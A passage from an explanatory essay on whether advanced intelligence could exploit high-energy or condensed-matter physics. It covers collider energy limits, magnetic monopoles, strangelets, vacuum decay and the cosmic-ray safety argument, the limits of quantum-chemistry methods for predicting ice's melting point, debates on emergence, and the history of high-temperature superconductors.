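| Crystals, if they work | 10¹³ | 100 million km | 0.13 light-years |
| Rough limit for empty space | 10¹⁸ | 1,000 km | 12 million km |

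The metal cavities that accelerate particles spark if their electric field gets too strong. A plasma is a gas whose electrons have already separated from their atoms, so it can't break down in the same way. A laser pulse pushes the plasma's electrons aside, and the wave of charge behind the pulse can accelerate a particle. These fields are strongest over short distances, and *High-energy Particle Colliders* estimates that they would average only 2.5 × 10⁸ to 5 × 10⁹ volts per metre in a practical collider. Zimmermann (2018) says in *Future Colliders for Particle Physics* that plasma machines also still need large improvements in cost and performance.

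The last row of the table is a limit set by known physics. At about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ volts per metre, an electric field starts to pull electrons and positrons out of empty space, which drains the field. Ordinary atoms break apart in much weaker fields. *SETI at Planck Energy* (Lacki, 2015) estimates that a Planck-energy accelerator made of normal matter would be several thousand times as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

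A ring-shaped accelerator lets particles pass through the same equipment many times. But charged particles radiate energy when they turn, and the loss per lap grows as the fourth power of their energy, so rings stop helping at extreme energies.

The difficulty is concentrating enough energy in a single particle, not producing it. The Planck energy is about two billion joules, roughly what a tank of petrol contains. In 2017 the LHC's two beams together held a third of that, but it was spread across some 600 trillion protons.

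Even a machine that reached the Planck energy would rarely produce the collisions physicists want. Particles at higher energies are smaller targets for the interactions they are looking for, while uninteresting collisions stay common. Lacki calculates that only one proton collision in 10⁴¹ at the Planck energy would show any Planck-scale physics. Seeing one would take roughly the energy released by converting a hundred Suns entirely into energy. Colliding neutrinos would waste much less, but would still require the energy contained in a tenth of the Moon's mass.

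A superintelligence might still reach higher energies than today's machines. *Ultimate Colliders* (2023) says cost is the main limit on future colliders, and estimates that roughly tripling the budget would increase the highest energy by a factor of three to ten. A plasma accelerator built in space, as long as the Earth's equator and averaging 5 × 10⁹ volts per metre, would give each particle 2 × 10¹⁷ eV, almost 30,000 times what the LHC was designed for. Nobody knows whether anything new happens at that energy.

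Cleverer methods may also exist. Brooks mentions a speculative proposal to make excited nuclei throughout a crystal release all their energy as a single photon. Thirty grams of excited iridium holds enough energy for one photon at the Planck energy. Nobody knows how to put 10²³ nuclei into the required shared quantum state, but the scheme relies on known laws, and a much better engineer might make more progress on it.

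### Why most heavy particles make poor tools

If the machine works and makes a new heavy particle by combining two ordinary ones, the new particle can normally decay back into the same two, at a rate related to the rate of production. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) use this rule in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* to argue that microscopic black holes would vanish at once, and it applies to heavy particles generally. The Higgs boson lasts about 2 × 10⁻²² seconds, during which light travels less than a thousandth of the width of an atom.

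Colliders also produce particles in tiny quantities. Between 2015 and 2018, the LHC made roughly eight million Higgs bosons in each of its two largest detectors. If physicists could have kept them all, the bosons together would have weighed less than a hundredth as much as a bacterium.

A heavy particle can last if it carries a conserved quantity that lighter particles can't carry away, just as the electron lasts because no lighter particle has electric charge. A few such particles would still be useless unless each had an effect far out of proportion to its size. Physicists have thought of three things that could have such an effect: a particle that destroys protons, a form of matter that converts other matter, and a change in empty space.

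### Magnetic monopoles

If you cut a bar magnet in half, you get two smaller magnets, each with a north and a south pole. A magnetic monopole would be a particle with only one pole. *Magnetic monopoles* (Mitsou, 2026) reviews the long search for them. Paul Dirac showed in 1931 that monopoles, if they exist, would explain why electric charge always comes in whole units. In 1974 Gerard 't Hooft and Alexander Polyakov independently found that grand unified theories, which merge the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces, require monopoles. Each of these monopoles would have a mass of at least 10²⁴ eV, or about two billionths of a gram, similar to that of a human cell.

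In such theories protons can decay, but the process is so heavily suppressed that it is extremely rare. Curtis Callan and Valery Rubakov worked out in the early 1980s that a monopole would remove the suppression. Sideways motion normally keeps a charged particle from reaching the centre of whatever it is orbiting or passing. Near a monopole, nothing keeps some particles from the centre, and the monopole's field prevents them from coming back out as the same kind of particle. A proton that meets a monopole can turn into a positron and a pion.

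*Searches for new particle physics by methods of classical and neutrino astronomy* (2026) notes that the monopole survives the reaction that destroys a proton, which releases about a billion eV. It can then destroy another proton. Monopoles would therefore provide the missing way to speed up proton decay and use ordinary matter as fuel.

Theorists still disagree about the details of the catalysis. *Monopole catalysis with massive fermions* (2026) describes the incoming particles as reaching the monopole's core, while *Bring Your Own Instanton* (2026) finds that they don't have to. In simplified calculations that ignore the particles' masses, some collisions seem to produce half a particle, which is hard to interpret. But both papers accept that the catalysis happens if the monopoles exist.

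Mitsou gives the catalysis a strength similar to that of the strong nuclear force, so this estimate uses a target area of 10⁻²⁶ square centimetres divided by the monopole's speed as a fraction of the speed of light. With this area, the reaction rate doesn't depend on the monopole's speed. Without corrections for slow monopoles, one monopole in water would destroy about 200 million protons and neutrons a second and give off 0.03 watts. Forty thousand monopoles, together weighing less than a tenth of a milligram, would supply a kilowatt and use up less than a milligram of water a year.

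Someone would have to find or make monopoles first. MACRO, a detector under an Italian mountain, found none in the 1990s, which limits the flow to about 140 a year through each square kilometre. IceCube, a detector in the Antarctic ice, searched for monopoles that destroy protons. *Monopoles at Future Neutrino Detectors* (2025) gives its limits, which work out at between one and ten a year per square kilometre, depending on how readily the monopoles destroy protons. If ten a year arrived per square kilometre, and somebody could stop and collect every one that hit the Earth, a year's catch would produce about 140 megawatts, as much as a small power station.

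The Earth's heat also limits how many monopoles could already be in the ground. About 47 trillion watts of heat flow out of the planet's interior. Even if monopoles produced all of it, there could be at most one for every three million tonnes of rock, on the same assumptions as before. There may well be none. According to cosmic inflation, the leading theory of the early universe, space expanded so fast that it spread any existing monopoles too thinly for anyone to find.

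Making a monopole would take only about 160,000 joules, and the monopole would yield that much energy in roughly ten weeks. But all the energy used to make it has to go into a single orderly knot of fields. Theorists expect that two particles colliding with enough energy would almost never form such a knot, and would nearly always produce a spray of ordinary particles instead. A superintelligence would need a way to assemble the knot deliberately, and nobody has proposed one.

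### Strange matter

Protons and neutrons contain up and down quarks. The strange quark is heavier, and particles that contain it decay in about a nanosecond or less. But quarks of the same kind can't share a state, so when many are packed together, some have to take higher-energy states. Adding a third kind of quark makes a new set of low-energy states available. In a large enough lump, the energy saved might outweigh the strange quarks' extra mass.

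According to the Bodmer–Witten hypothesis, a lump of up, down and strange quarks would be more stable than iron. In that case, nearly all the matter around us would be in a less stable state. *Coexistence of strange quark stars and neutron stars* (2026) explains why atoms survive anyway. For a nucleus to convert, many of its quarks would have to become strange quarks at almost the same moment, and the rate for that is negligible.

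Nobody can yet calculate from the theory of quarks whether the hypothesis is true. *Strangelet Searches from Neutron Stars, Binary Mergers, and Gamma-Ray Bursts* (Das, 2025) compares two simplified models. In one, small lumps called *strangelets* are stable above a minimum size, which is between 50 and 200 protons' worth of quarks. In the other, they usually decay within about 100 nanoseconds.

The danger depends mostly on a strangelet's electric charge. A negative strangelet would attract nuclei and could grow by absorbing them one after another, whereas a positive one would repel them and sit inside a cloud of electrons. Ellis and colleagues regard stable negative strangelets as extremely unlikely, because strange quarks are heavier and so there would be too few of them to cancel the positive charge, but they acknowledge that nobody has proved this. A positive strangelet might be more useful,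 since you could feed it neutrons, which have no charge, and stop at any time.

Searches for strangelets, which are small lumps of strange matter, have found none. The NA52 experiment at CERN collided lead nuclei and saw no strangelets, according to *Finding strangelets in cosmic rays from HESS J1731-347* (2025). HESS J1731-347 is an unusually light neutron star that some astronomers suspect is made of strange matter. *Strange quark matter as dark matter* (2024) argues that lumps of strange matter could still make up the dark matter without contradicting observations.

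The collider results are weak evidence about whether strange matter is stable, because colliders are a bad place to make it. A strangelet would probably fall apart at energies of a few million eV per particle, and collisions of heavy nuclei reach temperatures of over a trillion degrees, equivalent to more than a hundred million eV per particle. Ellis and colleagues compare the chance of making one to that of producing an ice cube in a furnace. Someone trying to make one deliberately would keep everything cold, but would have to gather dozens of strange quarks before they decayed. In 2008 physicists knew of no nucleus with more than two strange quarks.

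### Decay of the vacuum

The Higgs field, which gives many particles their mass, has the same strength everywhere in empty space. Its energy is lower at this strength than at slightly higher or lower ones. If its energy were lower still at some much greater strength, our vacuum would be only *metastable*, like a ball resting in a hollow partway down a hill.

A bubble of the lower-energy vacuum would gain energy from its volume and pay for it with its surface. In the simplest case, a bubble of radius R has energy

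E = 4πR²σ − (4/3)πR³ε

where σ is the cost per unit area of the bubble's wall and ε is the energy released per unit volume. Bubbles with a radius smaller than 2σ/ε shrink. A larger one grows, at nearly the speed of light, and changes the properties of every particle it passes. Nothing made of atoms would survive.

If you extend the Standard Model to very high energies, the top quark, the heaviest known particle, makes the Higgs field unstable at around 10¹⁹ eV. *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026) calculates that the vacuum would be completely stable if the top quark's mass were below 171.53 ± 0.42 billion eV. *Constraining the real singlet extension of the Standard Model* (2026) gives the measured mass as 172.4 ± 0.7 billion eV, which is too close to that threshold to tell whether the vacuum is completely stable. If the vacuum is metastable, it should still last far longer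 than the universe's present age, provided nobody disturbs it. But the calculation assumes that no new particles appear over a huge range of energies, and finding one could change the answer.

Could somebody set it off? Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, asked 105 physicists, and 20 replied. On average they gave a 45.6% chance that the vacuum is metastable, although several who answered 50% meant that nobody can know. They then estimated the chance that arbitrarily advanced technology could trigger the decay of a metastable vacuum. Eleven said zero and five said 90% or more. (The paper gives the average as 18.8%, but five answers that high would bring it to at least 22.5% by themselves, so one of these figures must be wrong.)

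The five argued that a determined civilisation can eventually do anything physics allows. Some respondents suggested artificial black holes as the trigger. Brooks has sketched a black-hole factory that would focus two beams, each with a trillion particles of 10²² eV, to a point about 10⁻²⁹ metres across. Making each black hole would take as much energy as a large hydrogen bomb releases, and the black hole would weigh 28 grams and last 10⁻²² seconds. The beams would have to be aimed a hundred billion times more finely than the best gravitational-wave detectors can measure movement, which is to about 10⁻¹⁸ metres.

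Vacuum decay would destroy whoever caused it, so it would have no practical use, though it could matter as a threat or an accident.

### What cosmic rays have already tested

Most of those who answered zero gave reasons. The most common reason was that if anything could trigger vacuum decay, it would already have happened naturally. Safety reviews of colliders rely on a more careful version of this argument.

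Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, mostly protons. When one hits a proton at rest, most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward, so a cosmic ray needs about 10¹⁷ eV to match the LHC's head-on collisions at 1.4 × 10¹³ eV. Ellis and colleagues estimate that cosmic rays at or above that energy arrive at a rate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ per square centimetre per second. Over the Earth's whole surface and 4.5 billion years, that makes more than 3 × 10²² hits. They expected each of the LHC's two main detectors to see about 10¹⁷ collisions, so cosmic rays have produced as many collisions on the Earth alone as about a hundred thousand LHC programmes would. For all the stars in the visible universe, the equivalent is about 10³¹ LHC programmes.

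The argument has needed two corrections. First, cosmic-ray debris moves fast and might fly straight through the Earth, whereas a collider can leave its products almost at rest. Ellis and colleagues therefore also considered white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even neutral black holes and have survived. Second, people can only find themselves somewhere that hasn't been destroyed, so our own survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) recounts that Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed and fixed this problem in 2005, when a collider at Brookhaven had already been running for five years on the basis of the flawed argument.

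The repaired argument is convincing for the LHC, but it covers much less of what a superintelligence might build. The most energetic cosmic rays carry around 10²⁰ eV. When one hits a proton at rest, the collision energy is about 4 × 10¹⁴ eV, only thirty times the LHC's. Head-on collisions between two cosmic rays can reach far higher energies, but they are rare.

More importantly, cosmic rays only show what happens when two particles collide at random. A designer could bring a trillion particles to one point, or store rare collision products and combine them while they are cold. Human laboratories already produce conditions that nature apparently doesn't. Physicists have cooled gases to less than a billionth of a degree above absolute zero, while the coldest known natural place is about one degree above it. So the claim that nature has already done every possible experiment is too strong.

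### The silent sky

Faster-than-light travel is the discovery people most often hope for, and the fact that nobody has visited us is weak evidence against it. Lacki points out that even at a few per cent of the speed of light, settlers could spread across the Galaxy in 1 to 100 million years, less than a hundredth of its age. The absence of any sign of them is known as the Fermi paradox. If faster-than-light travel were possible and easy to discover, visitors could also have come from any of a hundred billion other galaxies, which would make their absence more puzzling.

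This is weak evidence, because we might be alone or other civilisations might stay at home. It also doesn't rule out a method that worked only between places someone had already reached at ordinary speed, or inventions that nobody could see from another star. Lacki looked for signs of giant accelerators and found that steady neutrino sources with the power of a whole galaxy occur in fewer than one in a hundred large galaxies. But we would have missed even a Planck-energy accelerator in every galaxy if its owners ran it in short bursts.

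### What would all have to be true

High-energy physics would give a superintelligence a usable capability only if all of these held:

1. Something new exists at an energy a machine can reach, or nature has left a supply of it within reach.
2. It lasts long enough to do some work.
3. A tiny amount has a large effect on ordinary matter.
4. The user can control the effect and survive it.
5. The effect is consistent with stars, planets and old rocks having lasted as long as they have.

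Magnetic monopoles come closest to being usable. If grand unified theories are right, the main obstacle is obtaining any. Positively charged strangelets might also be usable, but it is uncertain whether they can exist. Vacuum decay is not usable, because no engineering could control it.

Physicists had thought of all three by the mid-1980s, using theories they already had. If a superintelligence ran a power station on monopoles, people would be astonished that it had found any, but they could understand how the station worked.

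## If the laws are known, why is matter still hard to predict?

Almost every machine people have built works through electrons and nuclei at ordinary energies. Erwin Schrödinger published the basic equation for their behavior in 1926. Three years later Paul Dirac wrote that the laws behind most of physics and all of chemistry were completely known, and that the only difficulty was that applying them exactly led to equations "much too complicated to be soluble". Computers now solve many of these equations approximately, but the answers can be poor. For example, calculations with one of the most widely used approximations give ice a melting point of 112 °C instead of 0 °C.

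### Counting the numbers in a quantum state

Nuclei are thousands of times heavier than electrons, so chemists usually treat the nuclei as fixed and solve for the electrons around them. In suitable units, the formula for the electrons' energy is:

H = −½ Σ ∇ᵢ² − Σ Zₐ/rᵢₐ + Σ 1/rᵢⱼ

The ∇² terms give the energy of the electrons' motion. The Z/r terms describe the attraction between each electron and each nucleus, and the 1/r terms describe the repulsion between each pair of electrons. Because electrons repel one another, the likely position of each depends on the positions of all the others, and you have to describe them together. Without that repulsion, you could more or less solve for them one at a time.

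If each particle has only two states, up and down, that description needs two numbers for one particle and four for two particles (up-up, up-down, down-up and down-down). Each further particle doubles the count, so 300 particles need 2³⁰⁰ numbers, or about 10⁹⁰. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a computer that stored one number on every atom could describe only about 265 particles.

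Real electrons have even more possible arrangements, because each can be in many places. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom have 28 electrons between them. If each electron can take ten positions along each direction in space, there are about 10⁶³ arrangements to track, counting spin and treating the electrons as interchangeable.

This arithmetic rules out writing down the complete state, but hardly anyone needs it. A chemist usually wants a few numbers, such as the energy of a molecule, and most ordinary materials are in states much simpler than the full list allows. The practical question is how much accuracy you lose by approximating.

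### Density functional theory

In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the density of the electrons, meaning the average number at each point in space, is in principle enough to determine their lowest possible energy. The density is one number per point, however many electrons there are. On the same coarse grid, the electron density of the sodium and chlorine atoms would take a thousand numbers to describe, instead of 10⁶³.

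A year later Kohn and Lu Sham turned the proof into a practical method, *density functional theory*. You replace the real electrons with imaginary ones that ignore each other and move in a shared field, which you adjust until they have the right density. The energy is then:

E = T + V + U + Eₓc

T is the imaginary electrons' energy of motion, V is their attraction to the nuclei, and U is the repulsion you would get if the electrons were a smooth cloud of charge. Eₓc covers everything else, mainly the way real electrons avoid one another. The 1964 proof guarantees that an exact Eₓc exists but doesn't show how to calculate it, so chemists have invented hundreds of approximations, called functionals. The simplest one treats the electrons at each point as part of a uniform gas with the same density.

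These functionals are known to underestimate a semiconductor's *band gap*, the range of energies that no electron in it can have. The width of the gap determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell can absorb. Silicon's gap is about 1.1 eV, but the simplest functionals give roughly half of that. For germanium, the material in the first transistor, they give almost no gap, so it comes out as a metal. Part of the reason is that the slope of the exact Eₓc should jump when you add an electron to a filled set of states, while in the simple approximations it changes smoothly.

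A more expensive method, known as GW, treats the repulsion between electrons more carefully. Its best versions get many gaps nearly right, but in one well-known comparison they missed by about 8% for diamond, which is a very simple crystal, and by 11% for zinc oxide. In its usual form, the time it takes grows as the fourth power of the number of electrons, compared with the third power for density functional theory. Suppose a supercomputer needs one minute for the cheap calculation on 100 electrons and 100 minutes for GW. Larger samples then take this long:

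| Electrons | Density functional theory | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

A superintelligence might find much better approximations, but nobody knows how accurate a fast method could be for the materials engineers care about.

Even a perfect method would need an accurate description of the material. The figures above are for ideal crystals. To predict the band gap of a real piece of silicon, you would also need to know its temperature, its impurities and whether its atoms form a crystal.

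### How well can anyone calculate the melting point of ice?

Water is a good test because its melting point is well known. Simulating melting means following hundreds of molecules for a long time, which usually takes too much computation even with density functional theory. Researchers instead run the slow calculation on many small samples and train a neural network to reproduce the results. The network then computes the forces between molecules thousands of times faster, but it also reproduces the errors in its training data.

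Princeton researchers used this approach to simulate the first steps of water freezing. Roberto Car, who had helped invent simulations based on quantum laws more than 35 years earlier, said the work was "like a dream come true" (Princeton Engineering, *Ice nucleation*, 2022).

Car and his colleagues later tested how far such simulations can be trusted. *Assessment of First-Principles Methods in Modeling the Melting Properties of Water* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared four functionals with MB-pol, a model of water that other researchers built from very accurate calculations on small clusters of molecules. The table also includes results for PBE and its two refinements from *Understanding the Density Maximum of Water with Machine Learned Potentials* (2026), and a result for RPBE-D3 from *Accurate Thermophysical Properties of Water using Machine-Learned Potentials* (2026).

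| Approximation | Calculated melting point of ice |
|---|---|
| PBE | 112 °C |
| PBE, with long-range attraction between molecules added | 67 °C |
| SCAN | 57 °C |
| SCAN0 | 49 °C |
| PBE0, with long-range attraction added | 41 °C |
| revPBE-D3 | 40 °C |
| revPBE0-D3 | 30 °C |
| RPBE-D3 | 11 °C |
| MB-pol | −11 °C |
| Measured | 0 °C |

Melting is so hard to calculate because ice and water are equally stable at the melting point, and one degree away they differ by only about 0.0002 eV per molecule. An error of 0.001 eV in that difference moves the calculated melting point by about four degrees. In 2025 a team at Microsoft trained a neural network to serve as the functional itself, and it predicted the energy needed to pull small molecules apart to within about 0.04 eV. That is excellent by the standards of chemistry, but an error of that size would be far too large for predicting melting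 if it didn't mostly cancel between the ice and the water.

Hydrogen nuclei cause a further problem because they are light enough for their quantum motion to matter. With MB-pol, this motion adds 0.3852 eV per molecule to ice and 0.3844 eV to water, so its effect on melting depends on the small difference between two large numbers. In experiments, ice made with tritium, a hydrogen isotope three times as heavy, melts 4.5 degrees higher than ordinary ice. Heavier nuclei show less quantum behaviour, so quantum motion must lower the melting point of ordinary ice. Li and colleagues found that in calculations with all four functionals, it instead raised the melting point by 7 to 19 degrees.

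Adding the quantum motion made the physics more realistic but moved the predicted melting point further from the measured value in all five models. Some of the earlier agreement with experiment must have come from errors that happened to cancel.

It is also hard to train a model to imitate a functional accurately. Li and colleagues list four neural networks and similar models that different groups trained on the same functional, revPBE0-D3. In simulations that leave out the quantum motion of the nuclei, the four models give melting points for ice ranging from −27 °C to 23 °C. One of the four gives almost exactly the right density for liquid water, but *Training Dataset Matters for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025) found that this density was 8.2% higher than the functional itself gives, so the model matches real water only because it imitates the functional badly.

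Water is densest at about 4 °C, slightly above its melting point, which is why lakes freeze from the top. Some of the models reproduce this. RPBE-D3 gets it roughly right, placing the greatest density about six degrees above the model's own melting point, though that melting point is 11 degrees too high. Two of the functionals that Li and colleagues tested place the greatest density below the melting point.

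Quantum computers offer a way around the counting problem, because 300 two-state devices can be in a state that would take 2³⁰⁰ numbers to write down. In 2025 a team at Quantinuum used a quantum computer with error correction to calculate the energy of a hydrogen molecule, with an uncertainty of a few tenths of an electronvolt. The molecule has only two electrons, so a laptop can do the same calculation far more accurately. Quantum computers could be useful for molecules too large for a laptop to calculate accurately.

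### What mathematicians have proved about the limits

Some problems about matter are hard for reasons that faster computers won't remove, and these limits would apply to a superintelligence too.

In 2015, Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved that no general procedure can always work out whether a material has a *spectral gap* from the rule for how its particles interact. The spectral gap is the difference between a material's lowest energy and the next one up. If there is a gap, the material does not respond to very small disturbances when it is very cold. If there isn't, even the tiniest amount of energy can excite it. Their proof is about an endless flat grid of particles in which each particle affects only its neighbours, by the same rule everywhere.

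Their proof uses a rule under which the grid's lowest-energy state contains a record of a computer program running step by step, and whether there is a gap depends on whether the program ever stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A procedure that could always determine whether there is a gap would also decide whether every program stops, so it can't exist.

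The theorem applies to infinitely large systems. Real samples have finitely many atoms, and you can always calculate the gap for a finite sample in principle, even if it takes longer than the age of the universe. The particles in the proof also need an enormous number of internal states, and nobody knows of a natural material that behaves like them. The theorem doesn't rule out finding the answer for a particular material, and physicists have already proved whether several simple models have a gap.

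The result is a practical warning for physicists, who often simulate small samples of increasing size and assume that the trend continues. In a material like the one in the proof, the trend could hold for every size anyone could simulate and then reverse in a larger sample.

Finding the lowest-energy state of a finite sample can also be extremely hard. Suppose three magnetic atoms sit at the corners of a triangle, each pointing up or down, and the energy of each pair is lowest when its atoms point in opposite directions. Two atoms can be opposite, but the third will always match one of them. In a *spin glass*, conflicts like this occur throughout the material, and the best arrangement in one region may rule out the best one in the next. Francisco Barahona proved in 1982 that finding the best overall arrangement in a three-dimensional model of this kind is *NP-hard*. A fast method that always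 worked would also solve a huge number of other problems, including the hardest ones in scheduling and route planning, and almost no computer scientist thinks such a method exists.

The quantum version is probably harder still. Alexei Kitaev showed around 1999 that, for some quantum systems, finding the lowest energy would probably take too long even on a quantum computer. In 2009, Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete proved that a fast way to calculate density functional theory's exact Eₓc for every possible system could be used to solve all of those problems quickly too. A functional that is exact, universal and fast to compute is therefore unlikely, though chemists may still find one that is good enough for most purposes.

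These hardness results are about the worst cases, and the difficulty applies to real materials as well as computers. If nobody can quickly find the lowest-energy state of a spin glass, its atoms can't be relied on to reach that state quickly either, and a real sample gets stuck in some other arrangement. Similarly, graphite is the lowest-energy form of carbon at room temperature, but diamonds don't turn into graphite in practice. An engineer mostly needs to know what the atoms will do from a given starting point, which is an easier problem. Seth Lloyd showed in 1996 that a quantum computer can simulate the motion of such a system without the work growing exponentially with the number of particles.

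### Is more really different?

Some physicists think real matter is hard to predict from the equation because of *emergence* as well as limited computing power. Emergence means that large collections of particles behave in regular ways that aren't evident from the laws for single particles.

Philip Anderson's 1972 essay *More Is Different* is the classic statement of this view. Anderson accepted that ordinary matter obeys known laws, but he argued that being able to reduce the behaviour of matter to simple laws doesn't mean you can start from those laws and work out what matter will do. He emphasised *symmetry breaking*, in which the laws treat several possibilities alike but a real object settles into one of them.

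Anderson's example starts with ammonia, a molecule with a nitrogen atom on one side of a triangle of hydrogens. The nitrogen passes through the triangle tens of billions of times a second, so on average it spends equal time on each side. Sugar molecules also come in two mirror-image forms with almost exactly the same energy, but they are too big to flip. Living things make only one of the forms. You couldn't work out which one from Schrödinger's equation, because that depends on the history of life on Earth.

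In 2000, Robert Laughlin and David Pines called Schrödinger's equation for electrons and nuclei the theory of everything for the everyday world, but argued that it explains very little of that world. Some properties of very cold materials are exact to many decimal places, even in impure samples. An approximate calculation can't explain an exact result, so they credited these properties to "higher organizing principles" and said that the deductive link many physicists hope for doesn't exist.

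They were right that the explanation doesn't come from calculating every electron. But Laughlin himself had explained one of these exact results in 1981, using a short, general argument from quantum mechanics. He derived the result from known laws without calculating the details, but someone had to know about the effect before they thought of looking for such a derivation.

The most direct challenge to Carroll's framework is *On Effective Field Theories and Emergence* (2020), by the cosmologist George Ellis (not the Ellis of the collider safety review). He was replying to Thomas Luu and Ulf-G. Meißner, who had argued that effective field theories can explain the behaviour of larger things in terms of their parts, and that this rules out *strong* emergence, meaning behaviour that nobody could deduce from the parts even in principle.

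Ellis accepts that effective theories work very well for nuclei and particles, but he denies that they can derive solids and liquids from the particles that make them up. Crystals are a counterexample to Luu and Meißner's claim that a large-scale theory has the same symmetries as its ingredients. The laws for electrons and nuclei treat every point in space alike, but a crystal has atoms at some points and gaps at others. Ellis also points out that people have to choose what an effective theory will describe, such as protons or sound waves, before they can write it down, and they make that choice by looking at the large-scale behaviour. He adds that standard textbooks on solids don't list effective field theory in the index.

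His argument works against Luu and Meißner's recipe, but physicists use effective field theories more broadly than that. Weinberg's theory of slow pions, one of the first, depends on a broken symmetry, and physicists have since written similar theories for sound in crystals. The point about choosing what to describe is stronger. It shows that physicists use observation to help build these theories, but the behaviour could still follow from the laws.

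*Reduction, Emergence and Renormalization* argues that a system's behaviour can be emergent and still be derived from the behaviour of its parts. The boiling of water in a kettle follows from the behaviour of a finite number of atoms, even though the usual mathematics makes boiling perfectly sharp only in a system with infinitely many particles. The infinite system is an idealisation, and the change in a real kettle is very slightly blurred.

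Much of this dispute becomes clearer if you imagine someone solving the equation exactly for a real piece of matter. If the solution agreed with experiment, only the calculation had been missing. If it disagreed, and nobody had made a mistake about what was in the sample, physicists would need a new law. Anderson expected agreement. Ellis argues that people can't get from the parts to the whole without information from the higher level, but he doesn't offer an experiment in which an electron in a solid violates the equation. The hardness theorems give no reason to expect disagreement either, because they assume the equation is correct and are only about how difficult it is to solve.

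### The argument about freezing water

This dispute has also come up in debates about AI. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Dickson (2024) argued that mathematical proofs can't guarantee how AI systems will behave in the physical world, partly because physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. In the comments, two readers disagreed about whether known physics determines the freezing point of water.

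One of them, who had worked on molecular simulations, defended known physics. This commenter claimed that if you simulated water on a magical computer of unlimited power, using only the Standard Model, with no approximations and no adjustable numbers, it would freeze at the right temperature. The argument removed one ingredient at a time:

1. The weak force causes certain radioactive decays, and gravity between molecules is negligible, so neither matters for freezing.
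2. The strong force holds the nuclei together. Supercomputers can calculate the mass of a proton from it, though an oxygen nucleus, with 16 protons and neutrons, is far too hard to do the same way. Approximate theories of the nucleus cover the rest.
3. That leaves nuclei, electrons and light. Two very different measurements of the strength of electromagnetism agree to about one part in a hundred million, and predictions for helium, which has two electrons, are right to within parts per million.
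4. It is very hard to invent a new effect that changes large collections of atoms without also showing up in precise measurements of single ones.

The other commenter was sceptical, mainly because nobody works this way. Physicists simplify optical fibres, friction and semiconductors in different ways, and they usually choose the simplifications with the help of measurements of the system itself. Engineers then build in large safety margins against whatever the simplifications miss. The sceptic thought that a highly educated person who knew quantum field theory but had never seen water freeze would have no idea that it forms ice VII, a crystal that appears at tens of thousands of atmospheres. The sceptic agreed that you can rule out particular effects such as gravity, but not every effect that might appear only when huge numbers of particles come together.

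The defender took seriously the worry that researchers might adjust their simulations to match experiment, but cited the band-gap problem as evidence against it. For decades everyone in the field knew that the standard method gave band gaps that were too small, and they still published the wrong numbers. The melting points in the table also support this reply, since anyone quietly adjusting a simulation to match experiment would have made ice melt near 0 °C.

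They agreed more than their tone suggests. The defender conceded that the sceptic was probably right about formal proofs, and was only claiming what a computer that could never be built would find. The sceptic was mostly describing what people can do with real computers. Another reader pointed out that Carroll would accept nearly all of this, because he never claimed that the laws make large systems easy to predict.

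The recent calculations support the sceptic on the practical point. MB-pol comes closest to a derivation, because its builders fitted it to calculated energies instead of measurements on liquid water, but its melting point for ice is off by 11 degrees. The researchers who calculated that melting point also relied heavily on observation, since they put the known crystal structure of ice into the simulation rather than predicting it.

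The remaining disagreement is about effects that appear only in large collections of particles. These effects resemble the non-local forces among Carroll's loopholes. Simulations of water can't settle the disagreement, because if an unknown effect moved the melting point by a few degrees, nobody using present methods could tell that shift from an ordinary error in the functional. The evidence against such an effect comes from precise measurements on atoms and from the general argument for effective field theory, neither of which depends on simulating water.

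## What have surprises within known laws looked like?

The behavior of matter is hard to calculate, so people have mostly learned what it can do by trying things. Some results surprised experts even though they involved no new physical law. This section covers cases from superconductors, a hydrogen bomb, electronics and bacteria. It also includes two famous false alarms, because a real surprise and a mistake can look alike for the first few weeks.

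### High-temperature superconductors

A superconductor carries electric current with no resistance below a critical temperature. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered this in 1911, in mercury cooled to about 4 kelvin (K), or four degrees above absolute zero. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained it in 1957. An electron moving through the metal pulls the positively charged atoms slightly towards it, and this distortion attracts a second electron. The electrons form pairs, which all move together without scattering.

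The attraction between the electrons is weak, so a little heat breaks the pairs. By 1973 the highest temperature at which any known material superconducted was only 23 K, and many physicists doubted that atomic vibrations could raise it much beyond 30 K.

In their Nobel lecture, *Perovskite-Type Oxides*, Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller (1987) recall that they began looking for a better superconductor in the autumn of 1983, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich. They searched among metal oxides, which seemed an odd choice because most oxides conduct badly. In January 1986 they saw signs of superconductivity at up to 35 K in an oxide of barium, lanthanum and copper. Little more than a year later, several groups had passed 90 K, according to Physics Today's *Superconductivity seen above the boiling point of nitrogen*. Cooling became much cheaper because liquid nitrogen, which boils at 77 K, was now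 cold enough. When physicists met in New York on 18 March 1987 to discuss the results, more than a thousand crowded outside the ballrooms before the doors opened.

Superconducting oxides weren't a complete surprise, but almost nobody expected them to work at such high temperatures. Time magazine mentioned that the theorist Marvin Cohen was among those who had predicted superconducting oxides two decades earlier. The oxide he had worked on superconducted only below 1 K.

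Physicists have no reason to think the electrons in these copper oxides, called *cuprates*, break any known law. Yet after forty years they still disagree about why the electrons pair up. *40 years of cuprate high-Tc superconductors* (Bathinda, 2026) describes three schools of thought, which all start from the fact that the copper atoms in an untreated cuprate act as tiny magnets pointing in alternating directions. Superconductivity appears when chemists weaken this pattern by changing the number of electrons.

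Some physicists think that fluctuations in the magnetic pattern bind electrons into pairs, as vibrations of the atoms do in ordinary superconductors. One difficulty, which Anthony Leggett pointed out, is that the fluctuations come from the same electrons that are pairing up, so the attraction should weaken as more pairs form.

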